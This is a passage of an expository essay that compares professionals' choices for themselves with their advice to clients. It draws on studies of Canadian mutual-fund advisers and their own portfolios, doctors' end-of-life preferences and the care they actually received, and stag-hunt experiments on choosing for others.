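The data came from two firms whose advisers recommend mutual funds and carry out the trades clients agree to. These advisers can sell any company's funds, and they have an obvious conflict of interest because the fund companies pay them commissions. Canadian law requires them to treat clients fairly and honestly, but does not require them to put clients' interests ahead of their own.

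The 2018 manuscript of *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* uses records from 1999 to 2013 that cover 4,407 advisers and 488,263 clients. Of the advisers, 3,276 had a personal portfolio at their own firm, and identifiers link each of these portfolios to that adviser's clients. Most of the other advisers were beginners. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if she chose to show it to them.

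Linnainmaa and colleagues compared each adviser's own behaviour with the average behaviour of her clients. They measured habits that earlier research had linked to poor results, including return chasing and a lack of diversification. Return chasing means buying funds because they have recently done well. They measured lack of diversification by how much a portfolio's value fluctuated for reasons unrelated to the world share market. The fund charges in the table are the published figures, and the other figures are from the manuscript.

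| Measure | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share in actively managed funds | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Rank of funds bought by past year's return (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
| Purchases and sales per year, as a share of the portfolio | 31.5% | 40.0% |
| Yearly fluctuation unrelated to the world market | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Yearly fund charges | 2.35% | 2.44% |

Advisers did slightly worse than their clients on every measure, although the difference in the first row could easily be chance.

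To compare returns, Linnainmaa and colleagues had to allow for risk, since a portfolio of shares should earn more on average than one of bonds. They estimated

*r* − *f* = *α* + *β*₁*F*₁ + … + *β*₆*F*₆ + *e*

where *r* is the portfolio's return in a given month and *f* is the return on safe government bills. Each *F* is the return on a standard source of risk, such as the Canadian share market or long-term bonds, each *β* is the portfolio's exposure to it, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is *α*, the return that remains after allowing for these risks. It was about −3 percent a year for both groups after all fees. This doesn't mean that clients' savings shrank by 3 percent a year. If a passive mix with the same risks had returned 7 percent, they would have earned about 4.

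Before fund charges, risk-adjusted returns (*α*) were statistically indistinguishable from zero for both groups, so most of the shortfall came from the charges. The published difference between advisers' and clients' returns ranged from −0.10 to +0.16 percentage points a year, depending on which risks the calculation included.

That near-equality depends partly on a rebate. An adviser who buys a fund for herself earns the commission on it, and Linnainmaa and colleagues assumed that she keeps 78 percent and her firm takes the rest. Before these commissions are counted, advisers in the manuscript did about 0.6 percentage points worse than clients. The rebate also gives an adviser some incentive to choose funds that pay commissions for her own account. If a fund charges 2.4 percent a year and pays a yearly commission of 1 percent, it costs a client 2.4 percent but costs her only 1.62 percent.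 An index fund charging 0.5 percent would still be much cheaper for her, so the rebate alone can't explain why she avoids one.

Linnainmaa and colleagues disclose that financial institutions supplied the data and C$55,000 in research support. The industry would presumably rather have its advisers found mistaken than self-serving, so a replication with independent funding would be useful.

### Whose beliefs are in the client's portfolio?

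Linnainmaa and colleagues tested whether advisers and clients invest alike because investors choose advisers who share their views. They followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the business. Most of those who stayed with the firm moved as a group to the same new adviser, so they had little say in the match. Before the move, more than 5 percent of a client's purchases coincided with his current adviser's purchases of the same fund, and about 1 percent with his future adviser's. After the move, the overlap with the new adviser more than quadrupled. A client's investments therefore change with his adviser, even when he did not choose the new one for her views.

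Advisers and their clients overlap less in the specific funds they choose than their similar averages suggest. About 80 percent of the funds that advisers bought were also bought or held by at least one of their clients, but nearly three-quarters of clients' purchases were of funds that their adviser neither bought nor held. The first figure is high partly because advisers had about 110 clients each on average. Even so, when an adviser bought a new fund, there was a 45 percent chance that at least one of her clients bought it in the same month, compared with at most 4 percent for the clients of a randomly chosen adviser.

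In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) examined how much of each client's money was in shares. Clients' own characteristics, including age and tolerance for risk, explained only 12 percent of the variation. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30 percent. According to the 2014 working paper version, if one adviser had 10 percentage points more of her own portfolio in shares than another, her clients had about 2.5 points more in shares than otherwise similar clients.

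An adviser can harm clients this way even if her funds charge low fees. A client about to retire usually needs a safer portfolio than someone in mid-career, but older clients in the study held far more in shares than they would have in a standard retirement fund.

### Do advisers buy bad funds to persuade clients?

An adviser might knowingly buy an expensive fund so that she can tell clients she owns it. She could still come out ahead if the extra commission exceeded the loss on her own savings. Linnainmaa and colleagues tested this by looking at former advisers, who no longer had clients to persuade. More than 400 advisers left the business during the study, and nearly 90 percent of them kept a portfolio at their old firm.

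Former advisers still put 98.6 percent of their money into actively managed funds, compared with 99.5 percent before they left. The funds they bought were as expensive as before relative to others of the same kind, at the 46th percentile of charges. They chased returns a little less and traded more. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), used a different sample and found that former advisers traded slightly less, if anything, and bought relatively more expensive funds. These details differ between the two versions, but former advisers did not switch to cheap funds in either.

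Two other results count against the idea that advisers bought bad funds to persuade clients. Advisers whose portfolios were large relative to their clients' invested more like their clients, although they should have been less willing to sacrifice their own money. The funds that advisers bought without their clients were more expensive and riskier, when they should have been better if advisers bought bad funds only for show. Advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

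The persistence after leaving could have other causes than sincere belief:

- A former adviser with an account at her old firm may now be following a colleague's recommendations.
- She may be reluctant to admit, even to herself, that she gave people bad advice for years.
- She may buy familiar funds out of habit, without any firm view that they are better.
- She may be unable to leave some funds without paying a charge. This could affect her remaining holdings, but not her choice of new funds, which the measures of cost and return chasing use.

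Habit and self-justification are not attempts to deceive clients, so the evidence against deliberate persuasion still holds if they explain former advisers' choices. But they make it harder to conclude that the advisers had considered index funds and rejected them. A survey of the returns the advisers expected from each kind of fund would help.

### Trades that served only the adviser

The 2015 draft also found clear signs of a conflict of interest, in an analysis that the 2018 manuscript omits. Many clients held funds with a deferred sales charge. The fund company typically pays the adviser 5 percent of the investment upfront and 0.5 percent a year afterwards. The client pays nothing upfront, but if he sells within seven years he pays a charge that shrinks each year.

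After the seven years, the adviser has a reason to move the client's money. She can collect another 5 percent by putting him into a new fund of the same type, or switch him to a version that usually pays her 1 percent a year. On a $10,000 investment, the switch raises her yearly commission from $50 to $100.

In a typical month, between 1 and 2 percent of clients who held such a fund sold it, but sales jumped when the charge expired. Linnainmaa and colleagues checked whether clients had been waiting to sell. In 88 percent of these sales the client bought another fund straight away, so few needed the cash. Among those who bought again, 88 percent chose a fund with the same kind of investments, compared with 38 percent in other months, so few were changing strategy. Most of the money went into the version with the higher yearly commission.

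The harm to the client is less clear than the benefit to the adviser. A switch can trigger a tax bill or start another seven years of sales charges, but otherwise it may not cost the client anything directly. Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that clients lose as a group because fund companies pay all commissions out of clients' money.

Advisers also chose differently for themselves. When an adviser and her client bought the same fund, their versions had the same charges and commissions only 45 percent of the time. Deferred-charge versions made up 64 percent of clients' assets and 46 percent of advisers' own. Comparing only fund names would miss this gap, so researchers should record the exact product and its terms.

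The draft nevertheless concludes that beliefs explain more than conflicts do. Differences in advisers' pay explained 0.4 percent of the variation in return chasing among different advisers' clients, and adding the advisers' own return chasing raised this to 11.2 percent. This comparison is weaker than it looks. Advisers who earned more did not have very different clients, but nearly everyone in the sample worked for commission, so the comparison can't show how the same advisers would have behaved on a salary.

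### How pay could act through belief

The two explanations may also be connected. Someone who thinks most people should buy an index fund and leave it alone is unlikely to become a commission-paid adviser, and would struggle to earn a living as one. An adviser who believes in expensive funds can recommend them honestly. Commissions could therefore fill the profession with sincere people who give costly advice, even if no adviser ever thinks about her commission.

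Linnainmaa and colleagues acknowledge that firms might hire such people on purpose, but doubt that firms in their sample did. The advisers were more like franchisees than employees, and the firms checked little beyond their licences. The researchers think an adviser's survival in the market depended on attracting enough clients. But this doesn't rule out selection, because an adviser also has to earn enough from those clients to stay in business, and commissions determine how much she earns from each kind of advice.

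Selection seems a more likely explanation for advisers' mistakes than training by the firm. Their return chasing, diversification and choice of expensive funds showed no clear trend over their first ten years. The 167 advisers with suitable records held about 99 percent of their own investments in active funds even before they had clients. However, they were often customers of the firm at that time, so another adviser may have chosen those funds for them.

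A ban on commissions would help distinguish the explanations if researchers could follow the same advisers and see the advisers' personal accounts. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Advice from existing advisers after the ban | Views of people who become advisers later |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers knowingly favour high commissions | Soon becomes cheaper | Little change |
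| Advisers are mistaken for reasons unrelated to pay | Little change | Little change |
| Pay attracts and keeps people with mistaken beliefs | Little change at first | More support for cheap funds |
| Advisers come to believe in what they are paid to sell | Changes slowly, if at all | More support for cheap funds after some time in the job |

Australia and the United Kingdom banned commissions in 2012 and 2013, so researchers could study the effects of a ban. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because a ban also removes the rebate on advisers' own purchases and may lead fund companies to change their prices. A cleaner design would randomly assign new recruits to a commission or a salary, and record what they believed and bought before they started and several years later. Comparing recruits with people who considered the job and turned it down would show how much selection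 occurs before training begins.

If advisers sincerely believe in their advice, banning commissions will change little at first, and teaching or testing advisers may help more. But if pay determines who enters and stays in the profession, a ban could still work over a decade or two as its members change. A near-zero gap between advisers' choices for themselves and for clients therefore doesn't prove that incentives are harmless.

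### Other professionals' own holdings

American employers often hire an adviser to choose the funds in their staff retirement plans, called 401(k) plans. Advisory firms have such plans for their own employees too. Dvorak (2014), in *Do 401k plan advisors take their own advice?*, compared advisers' plans with their clients' plans and found that they shared many funds and fund companies. But the funds that appeared only in clients' plans charged more than the funds the advisers held. Since advisers' pay often depends on what clients' funds charge, this looks like an incentive effect.

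In the Canadian data, by contrast, the funds that only advisers bought were the more expensive ones. Part of the American difference could be a case difference, because a client with a small plan may not qualify for the cheapest version of a fund. But both studies suggest looking separately at the choices that advisers and clients don't share, because a large overlap can hide differences in the rest.

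Fund company employees also seem to believe in their products. According to Linnainmaa and colleagues, Tomas Dvorak and Jigme Norbu found in 2013 that these employees put a disproportionate share of their retirement savings into their own firms' expensive, actively managed funds. Loyalty and the employer's choice of which funds to offer could also explain this result.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used the choices professionals made with their own money to find out what they believed. They studied managers who worked in securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages and selling investors a claim on the payments. After American house prices crashed, many people suspected that these managers had known about the danger and sold the investments anyway. If the managers had known, one would expect them to have protected their own homes.

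Cheng and colleagues took 400 managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their home purchases and sales in public records. They compared the managers with 400 share analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses in good years, which helps separate the effect of beliefs about housing from the effect of sudden wealth.

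During the boom of 2004 to 2006, the managers bought more second homes and moved to more expensive houses, and they did not sell before the crash. Their property investments did significantly worse than those of either comparison group. Most of them probably did not foresee the crash, but the evidence can't settle what any one manager believed, since he or she could have bet against housing elsewhere or wanted a bigger house whatever happened to its price.

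Cheng and colleagues also note that bad incentives can distort beliefs, and that their tests can't show why the managers were unaware. A person whose bonus depends on house prices may find reasons to expect them to rise. As with the Canadian advisers, people's choices for their own accounts can reveal a sincere belief without showing where it came from.

Fisch, Wilkinson-Ryan and Firth (2016), in *The Knowledge Gap*, found that professional advisers knew far more about finance than ordinary investors and made better investment choices. But advisers can choose better than the public and still do worse than a low-cost fund, so a study that compares them only with their clients may miss most of the loss relative to that fund.

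### Adding an outside standard

The remedy is to measure the client's outcome against a standard that does not depend on what the adviser does. Let *B* be the result of a suitable alternative, such as a low-cost index fund. Then

*B* − *Y*(client) = [*B* − *Y*(own)] + [*Y*(own) − *Y*(client)]

The left side is the client's total shortfall. The first bracket is the adviser's own shortfall, and the second is the self-client gap. A study that reports only the gap leaves out the adviser's own shortfall.

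The fair standard for the Canadian clients' returns is an *α* somewhat below zero, because a passive fund has charges too. For comparison, Foerster and colleagues used a family of retirement funds that charged 1.02 percent a year and gradually moved savers from shares into bonds. If such a fund matches the market before charges, its *α* is about −1 percent. The clients' *α* was −3 percent, so they fell short by about 2 points a year, or roughly C$1,100 on the average account of C$55,300. The self-client gap accounts for at most 0.16 points of this, or about C$90. The 2017 article by Foerster and colleagues compared charges alone and found that advised portfolios cost 1.5 points a year more than retirement funds of this kind.

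This shortfall is part of the residual loss even when the adviser's mistake is sincere. Competition did not remove it. Advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves had at least as many clients as those who bought cheap ones, probably because clients struggle to tell good advice from bad.

A fair standard uses an alternative that was available at the time, suited the client's needs and carried a similar risk. There must also have been good reason to prefer it beforehand. Index funds were available in Canada, where more than half of the 100 largest fund families offered one, and researchers had published evidence on the cost of active funds well before the end of the study. Expecting securitisation managers to have sold their homes in 2006, however, would rely on hindsight. The exact figure can also depend on which risks the calculation includes. In the 2018 manuscript, clients' *α* ranged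 from −2.4 to −3.2 percent for this reason.

An index fund is also the wrong comparison for a client who would never have bought one. When Canada introduced stricter rules for advisers in every province except Quebec, fewer households outside Quebec used an adviser. Foerster and colleagues used this change to estimate that having an adviser raised the proportion of a household's financial assets held in stocks by 30 percentage points. If stocks earn 6 points a year more than safe assets, this adds 1.8 points to the expected return, but it also adds risk. The 2014 paper estimated the extra fees at 1.7 points, so the average client may have earned about as much after fees as he would have without an adviser. He could have saved most of those fees by taking the same risk in a retirement fund.

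## Physicians' own end-of-life care and the problem of different preferences

An index fund gives researchers a fairly clear standard for judging an investment, but there is no similar standard for how much treatment a dying person should have, because the right amount depends partly on what that person wants. One popular argument uses doctors' own deaths as the standard. In *How Doctors Die*, Ken Murray (2011) described Charlie, an orthopaedic specialist who learned that he had pancreatic cancer. His surgeon had invented an operation that raised the chance of living five years from 5 to 15 percent, though with a poor quality of life. Charlie turned it down, closed his practice and spent his remaining time with his family.

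According to its publisher, Zócalo Public Square (2012), Murray's essay describes how doctors forgo much of the end-of-life treatment they offer to others. His reasons why patients receive such treatment included families who have to decide in a state of shock, patients' exaggerated faith in resuscitation, doctors' fear of lawsuits and a system that encourages too much treatment, according to Psychiatric Times' *Doctors Die Differently*. He did not mainly blame doctors' pay.

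Surveys strongly support the claim that doctors want little treatment at the end of life, but records of how they die give much less support to the claim that they receive less treatment than other people.

### What doctors say they want

The Johns Hopkins Precursors Study has followed former students of one American medical school for decades. In 2003, Joseph Gallo and colleagues reported questionnaire answers from 765 of these doctors, whose average age was 68. The doctors imagined having irreversible brain damage that left them unable to speak or recognise anyone, and said which of ten treatments they would want, such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) or a machine to help them breathe.

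Psychiatric Times reports that 64 percent of the doctors had an advance directive, a document that records a person's wishes in case he later cannot express them. About 20 percent of the general public had one. Doctors with a directive were more likely than the other doctors to refuse most or all of the treatments. But according to NEJM Clinician, the imagined patient had brain damage that might last a long time but no terminal illness. The doctors' answers may therefore be a poor guide to what they would want if they had cancer or heart failure.

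*Do Unto Others* (Periyakoil, Neri and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,081 doctors, nearly all under 40, who were finishing their specialist training at two Californian hospitals. The doctors filled in a mock advance directive with two options: not to prolong their lives, or to prolong them "as long as possible" within accepted medical standards. Of the doctors surveyed, 88.3 percent chose not to prolong their lives.

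The form's wording makes this result less striking. The option not to prolong life covered permanent unconsciousness, fatal illness, and any case in which "the likely risks and burdens of treatment would outweigh the expected benefits". Almost anyone could agree to refuse treatment that does more harm than good. People differ over how much benefit justifies a given burden, and the form had no question about that.

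In *Physicians' preferences for their own end of life*, Mroz, Dierickx and colleagues (2025) used a more precise scenario. They asked 1,157 physicians in Belgium, Italy, Canada, three American states and two Australian states to imagine having advanced cancer, severe pain and at most two weeks to live. The table gives the percentage who called each measure a good or very good option for themselves.

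| Measure | Physicians in favour |
|---|---|
| CPR | 0.5% |
| Breathing machine | 0.8% |
| Feeding tube | 3.5% |
| Fluids through a drip | 21.5% |
| Deep sedation until death | 58.9% |
| Euthanasia, if legal | 54.2% |
| Stronger symptom relief, even if it might hasten death | 93.6% |

Nearly all the doctors surveyed rejected CPR, but they disagreed about euthanasia, which 80.8 percent favoured in Belgium and 37.9 percent in Italy. Medical knowledge therefore does not determine what a person should want. The survey recruited volunteers through professional networks and social media, so it may have attracted people with a special interest in the subject. That could affect the euthanasia figures but is unlikely to explain the near-unanimous rejection of CPR.

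The same questionnaire asked what would be good for a patient in the same condition. In *Associations between physicians' personal preferences for end-of-life decisions* (2024), Mroz, Daenen and colleagues report that 99.1 percent of the physicians rejected CPR both for the patient and for themselves. The stated self-client gap was therefore almost zero for the treatment that features most in the popular argument. Answering both versions in one sitting may have encouraged doctors to be consistent, but there is little sign here that they would recommend resuscitation for a patient with two weeks to live while refusing it themselves.

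### What doctors receive

Joel Weissman and colleagues compared 2,396 physicians who died in four American states with 2,081 lawyers and 666,579 members of the general population (*How Doctors Die*, Harvard Medical School). *How U.S. Doctors Die* (Matlock, Yamashita and colleagues, 2016) used national records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to compare 9,947 physicians with 192,006 other people. *End-of-Life Care Received by Physicians Compared With Nonphysicians* (Wunsch, Scales and colleagues, 2019) matched 2,507 physicians in the Canadian province of Ontario with 7,513 people of the same age and sex from similar areas.

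The most recent figures come from Vishal Patel and colleagues, who examined 11.2 million American deaths. HealthDay's *Physicians Have Modestly Higher Likelihood of Dying at Home or Hospice* (2026) summarises their results. Hospice care aims to keep a dying person comfortable, while palliative care relieves symptoms at any stage of a serious illness. The table's treatment figures cover the last six months of life.

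| Deaths | Measure | Physicians | General or matched population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US states, 2004–2011 | Died in hospital | 27.9% | 32.0% |
| | Had surgery | 25.1% | 27.4% |
| | Had intensive care | 25.8% | 27.6% |
| US Medicare, 2008–2010 | Died in hospital | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| | Had intensive care | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| | Used a hospice service | 46.4% | 43.2% |
| Ontario, 2004–2015 | Died at home | 42.8% | 39.0% |
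| | Had intensive care | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| | Had palliative care | 52.9% | 47.4% |
| United States, 2020–2023 | Died at home or in hospice | 44.2% | 40.6% |

None of these differences is larger than 6 percentage points, and the difference in intensive care changes direction. Weissman's data fit Murray's claim best, but the comparison with lawyers weakens that support. Lawyers resemble doctors in education and income, and the two groups clearly differed only in the share who died in hospital (27.9 percent of physicians and 32.7 percent of lawyers). With only about 2,000 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 2 percentage points in surgery or intensive care.

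Matlock and colleagues expected doctors to spend less time in hospital than other people, but both groups spent about 12 days there in their last six months. Doctors used hospices a little more but also spent slightly longer in intensive care, 3.1 days compared with 2.8. Matlock and colleagues conclude that, if anything, doctors used slightly more care overall.

In Ontario, public insurance covers hospital care for everyone, so differences in cover are less likely to distort the comparison. After adjusting for other illnesses, Wunsch and colleagues found no clear difference in deaths at home, but doctors were 22 percent more likely to die in intensive care. Doctors with cancer died at home more often than other cancer patients (37.6 percent compared with 28.6 percent), but were also more likely to have chemotherapy in their last six months (37.9 percent compared with 29.8 percent). Some doctors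 apparently choose comfort, others choose to fight the disease, and some probably do one after the other. An average that showed no difference between doctors and other patients could hide this variation.

The largest gap comes from a 2016 study by Blecker and colleagues. Cryts's *Physicians less likely to die in hospitals and receive intense end-of-life care* reports that about 63 percent of physicians died in an institution, compared with 72 percent of other people. Becker's Spine Review's *Physicians are less likely to die in hospitals* reports that 38.3 percent of physicians died in hospital, only about 2 points fewer than in the general population. Most of the 9-point gap must therefore come from deaths in other institutions, such as nursing homes. Physicians were not significantly more or less likely to die in hospital than other health workers or highly educated people.

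Money and helpful relatives may explain much of that. In Ontario, doctors' home care cost more than other people's and their long-term institutional care cost less, and home care there can involve large private expenses. Wunsch and colleagues also suggest that doctors get better access to palliative care through colleagues and friends. Differences in care that come from such circumstances are weak evidence that an ordinary patient's doctor did anything wrong.

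Patel's figures show a real but modest difference. Out of every 100 physicians, three or four more die at home or in hospice than out of every 100 people in the general population. Wong and Dowling (2026), in *Physicians slightly more likely to die at home or hospice*, call this difference statistically non-significant, but the confidence intervals they report are far apart. They also note that the study could not adjust for income, education or insurance. Lawyers, engineers and scientists died at home or in hospice 41.1 percent of the time, much closer to the general population than to physicians, so education alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

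### Why the surveys and the records disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because people compare what doctors want with what patients get. Let *W* be the percentage of doctors who want a treatment, *T*(doctor) the percentage of doctors who receive it and *T*(patient) the percentage of patients who receive it. Then

*T*(patient) − *W* = [*T*(patient) − *T*(doctor)] + [*T*(doctor) − *W*]

In Weissman's data, about 28 percent of the general population and 26 percent of doctors received intensive care. Suppose that only 10 percent of the doctors would have wanted it (an invented figure). The difference between doctors' wishes and the general population's care is then 18 percentage points. But 16 of those points are the difference between doctors' wishes and their own care, and only the other 2, between doctors' care and the general population's, are a self-client gap.

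Patients also say they want less treatment than they get. Periyakoil and colleagues cite evidence that more than 80 percent of American patients wish to avoid hospital stays and intensive care at the end of life. The surveys and the records no longer conflict if doctors and patients want similar care and something prevents both groups from getting it.

Hypothetical questions also remove the uncertainty that makes real decisions hard. A doctor might refuse a breathing machine if she had two weeks to live, but accept one for pneumonia if she had an even chance of recovering. Researchers who look back from patients' deaths would count the machine as end-of-life treatment if she died, but would not include her if she recovered. Because they see only the patients whom treatment failed to save, the treatment looks more futile than it did when the patients agreed to it.

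Doctors may choose chemotherapy much more often when they are ill than their survey answers suggest. In *How do intensive care physicians wish to die?* (2026), 83.1 percent of 296 intensive care doctors said they would refuse chemotherapy that clearly could not cure them. Yet more than a third of the Ontario doctors with cancer had chemotherapy in their last six months of life. These were different doctors, and some in Ontario may have had good reason to hope for more time. Fewer than 30 percent of the intensive care doctors who received the survey answered it, so those who did may have unusual views.

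Wishes can change as death approaches. Psychiatric Times describes two later reports from the Precursors Study. In one, doctors whose physical health had declined and whose depression had worsened were more likely to want burdensome treatment. In the other, 60 percent of the doctors who had wanted the most treatment wanted less three years later, while 80 percent of those who had wanted the least still did. These percentages do not prove a general shift toward less treatment, since doctors who already wanted the most could only change by wanting less. But they do show that a healthy doctor's answer does not reliably predict what she will want when she is ill.

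Someone else often makes the decision for a dying person. A doctor who has had a severe stroke depends on relatives and on colleagues who may not know her wishes. In Gallo's 2003 survey, 46 percent of the doctors thought their own physician did not know their wishes or were not sure whether their physician did, although 89 percent thought their families probably or definitely knew. Ordinary patients may be no better prepared. According to *Patient preferences for communication with physicians about end-of-life decisions*, only 23 percent of 1,832 seriously ill patients had discussed their wishes about CPR with their physicians, and most of the others did not want to.

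The health system may determine care whatever patients and doctors prefer, which is the explanation that Matlock and colleagues find most worrying. They note that Medicare pays well for procedures but covers little of the practical help that people need to die at home. Doctors' families face the same shortage of night nurses as other families. If payment rules push both doctors and patients toward the hospital, both may lose a great deal while the self-client gap stays near zero, much as it did when advisers and their clients bought the same expensive funds.

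A generational change is a less convincing explanation. The doctors in the Medicare study died at an average age of 83, and many had trained before modern intensive care existed, whereas those in Periyakoil's study were mostly in their twenties and thirties. But the Precursors doctors were roughly of the older generation and also tended to refuse treatment. Testing whether younger doctors will die differently would take several decades.

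### Patients who want more treatment than doctors do

Suppose the records did show that doctors receive far less treatment than their patients. This still would not prove that patients receive too much, because the difference could be a preference effect. The operation that Charlie refused shows why. It raises the chance of surviving five years by 10 percentage points. Assume, for simplicity, that each additional survivor lives exactly 60 more months and that the operation costs every patient the equivalent of 3 healthy months in pain and recovery. If a patient values a month of life after the operation at *q* healthy months, he should accept when

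0.10 × 60 × *q* > 3, or *q* > 0.5

A doctor with a *q* of 0.3 would lose 1.2 healthy months by accepting, so she should refuse. A patient with a *q* of 0.8, perhaps because he badly wants to see his children grow up, would gain 1.8. Both know the same facts and both choose correctly. If the doctor talked him out of the operation because she would refuse it herself, she would impose a loss on him in the name of sparing him overtreatment. (The cost of 3 months and the values of *q* are invented.)

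Doctors and patients seem to want different end-of-life care, at least in some places. Gramelspacher, Zhou and colleagues (1997), in *Preferences of physicians and their patients for end-of-life care*, surveyed 78 physicians and 831 patients at an inner-city practice. As groups, they differed substantially in the care they wanted for themselves. Yet individual physicians' preference scores correlated with those of their own patients at 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Gramelspacher and colleagues could not say why. Patients may choose doctors who think as they do, or doctors may influence what their patients want. If doctors do influence their patients, a patient's stated wish would be a weak standard for judging the doctor's advice, because the advice helped to form it.

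Some of the apparent difference in preferences comes from ignorance. *Factors that predict outcome of intensive care treatment in very elderly patients* (2005) describes a study that asked people aged 65 or over whether they would want CPR if their hearts stopped. At first 41 percent said yes, but this fell to 22 percent after they learned that 10 to 17 percent of patients survive.

Suppose 10 percent of doctors of the same age would want CPR at the same odds (again an invented figure). Information would then close 19 points of the original 31-point gap, leaving 12. Those 12 points could still partly reflect information, because doctors know more than the survival rate. They have also seen what CPR does to a frail body and how survivors live afterwards. A researcher would have to give patients that knowledge too before attributing the remaining gap to preferences.

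Patients do not always want more treatment. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, a Taiwanese survey, nearly 90 percent of patients favoured supportive care when facing the end of life, but only 15.8 percent of physicians believed that their patients did, and about a third thought their patients favoured treatment to prolong life. A doctor who misjudges her patients in this way could overtreat them with good intentions. Asking patients what they want would address the problem, but changing how the doctor is paid might not.

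### Matching informed wishes to care

Records of what patients wanted when they understood their options, matched to the care they received, would provide much better evidence. In 2012, Gallo's team proposed a version of this, comparing the Precursors doctors' stated wishes with Medicare bills and interviewing the families of those who had died. *What matters when doctors die* reports interviews of this kind, which can reveal who made the decisions and why. But everyone in the Precursors Study attended medical school, so it cannot show whether other patients' wishes have less influence on their care.

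In a fuller study, researchers would recruit doctors and other people soon after they learned they had the same serious illness. The researchers would explain the likely results of each treatment, check that participants had understood, and ask what each person would want in several specific situations. Because wishes change, they would repeat the questions every month or two. They would also follow survivors, to avoid judging treatments only by their failures.

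Suppose 100 doctors and 100 other patients say, after a full explanation, that they don't want intensive care if they have little chance of recovery. If 30 of the patients and 28 of the doctors later receive it in those circumstances, being a doctor offers almost no protection, and the most likely cause is hospital routines or family decisions. If the numbers are 30 and 8, doctors are managing to avoid unwanted care that other patients receive. Different preferences couldn't explain either result, because the study compares each person's care with that person's own wishes.

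Even a difference of 30 to 8 could arise because hospitals respect colleagues more, or because doctors' relatives argue more effectively. To find out whether money causes the difference, researchers would have to compare hospitals that earn more from each extra treatment with hospitals that don't, as Johnson and Rehavi did for childbirth. The researchers should also count people who wanted treatment and did not get it, since a hospital on a fixed budget may have reason to give a dying patient too little.

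## How people choose for others when they have nothing to gain

Doctors answering a questionnaire earn nothing from the treatments they recommend, yet they often recommend treatments they wouldn't choose for themselves. This role effect, which comes simply from choosing for someone else, can be large enough to mistake for the result of a bad incentive. A researcher therefore can't assume that the self-client gap would be zero if agents had no conflict of interest.

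### What doctors choose and what they recommend

Ubel and colleagues (2011), in *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, sent American primary care physicians a description of a medical choice. They asked some of the physicians, picked at random, what they would choose if they were the patient, and asked the rest what they would recommend to a patient. Since the split was random and everyone read about the same illness, differences in knowledge or in the cases can't easily explain the results.

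In one scenario, the patient had colon cancer and could have one of two operations. Both cured 80 percent of patients without complications, but one had a higher death rate, while the other left a few patients with chronic diarrhoea, a blocked bowel, an infected wound or a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen for waste). Of the 242 physicians who replied, 37.8 percent chose the operation with the higher death rate for themselves, but only 24.5 percent recommended it to patients.

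The other scenario was an outbreak of bird flu. *What Would You Do, Doc?* (Gupta, 2011) reports that without treatment, 10 percent of infected people would die and 30 percent would spend about a week in hospital. Treatment would halve both figures but would itself kill 1 percent of patients and permanently paralyse 4 percent, so the total death rate would fall from 10 to 6 percent. Among 698 physicians, 62.9 percent would have refused the treatment for themselves, while 48.5 percent advised a patient to go without it.

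The gap was 13 to 14 percentage points in both scenarios, although no physician stood to earn a fee. Physicians who gave birth in California had a caesarean rate about 2 points below that of other mothers, but that figure comes from real births rather than questionnaire answers. Fewer than half of the physicians answered Ubel's questionnaires. Some of those who did may have recommended what they thought a typical patient would want, so part of the gap may reflect their beliefs about patients' preferences.

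It is also unclear whether the patients got the worse advice. Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2006), in *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?*, had already given the cancer problem to 87 people, most of them not health workers. In their version, one operation had a death rate of 20 percent. The other had a death rate of 16 percent, but each of the four complications affected 1 percent of patients. About half chose the operation with more deaths. Yet 90 percent of people in a pilot test had said that living with any of the complications was better than dying. For anyone who believes that, the operation with fewer deaths is better, because four in every hundred patients survive with complications instead of dying.

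If physicians make this mistake more often for themselves than for patients, the choices they make for themselves are the wrong benchmark. Ubel told American Medical News (2011) that he sometimes, but not always, expects doctors' recommendations to be "more dispassionate and objective and therefore better". The flu scenario is harder to judge, since some people would reasonably rather die than live with permanent paralysis.

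People without medical training can also choose differently for others than for themselves. According to Scientific American, researchers in Ann Arbor asked about 2,400 people to imagine a flu with a 10 percent death rate and a vaccine that would kill 5 percent. Patient Care Online's *Making theoretical avian flu vaccine choices* reports that 48 percent would take the vaccine themselves and 57 percent would give it to their child. Among those who played a doctor, 63 percent chose the vaccine, as did 73 percent of those who played a medical director.

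The direction of the difference between people's choices for themselves and for others can also depend on who is choosing. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* reports a survey about an intensive cancer therapy with a 1 percent chance of a benefit. Among physicians, 7 percent would have accepted the therapy themselves and 3 percent would have recommended it. Among healthy lay people, 10 percent would have accepted it and 21 percent would have recommended it.

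### A game played for a silent partner

Experiments with real money can remove the conflict of interest by design. Charness and Jackson (2007), in *The Role of Responsibility in Strategic Risk-Taking*, used a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate. Each player picks Stag or Hare. Hare always pays 8. Stag pays 9 if the other player also picks Stag, and 1 if he doesn't. If *p* is the chance that the other player picks Stag, Stag pays more on average only when

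9*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 8, or *p* > 7/8

The players were 96 students. They played 15 rounds for themselves and 15 in pairs, in which one student made the choices and a silent, anonymous partner received the same payoff. Students picked Stag 61.2 percent of the time for themselves and 43.9 percent of the time when a partner's money was also at stake. (DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt repeated the game with language models in *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking* (2026), which a later section takes up.)

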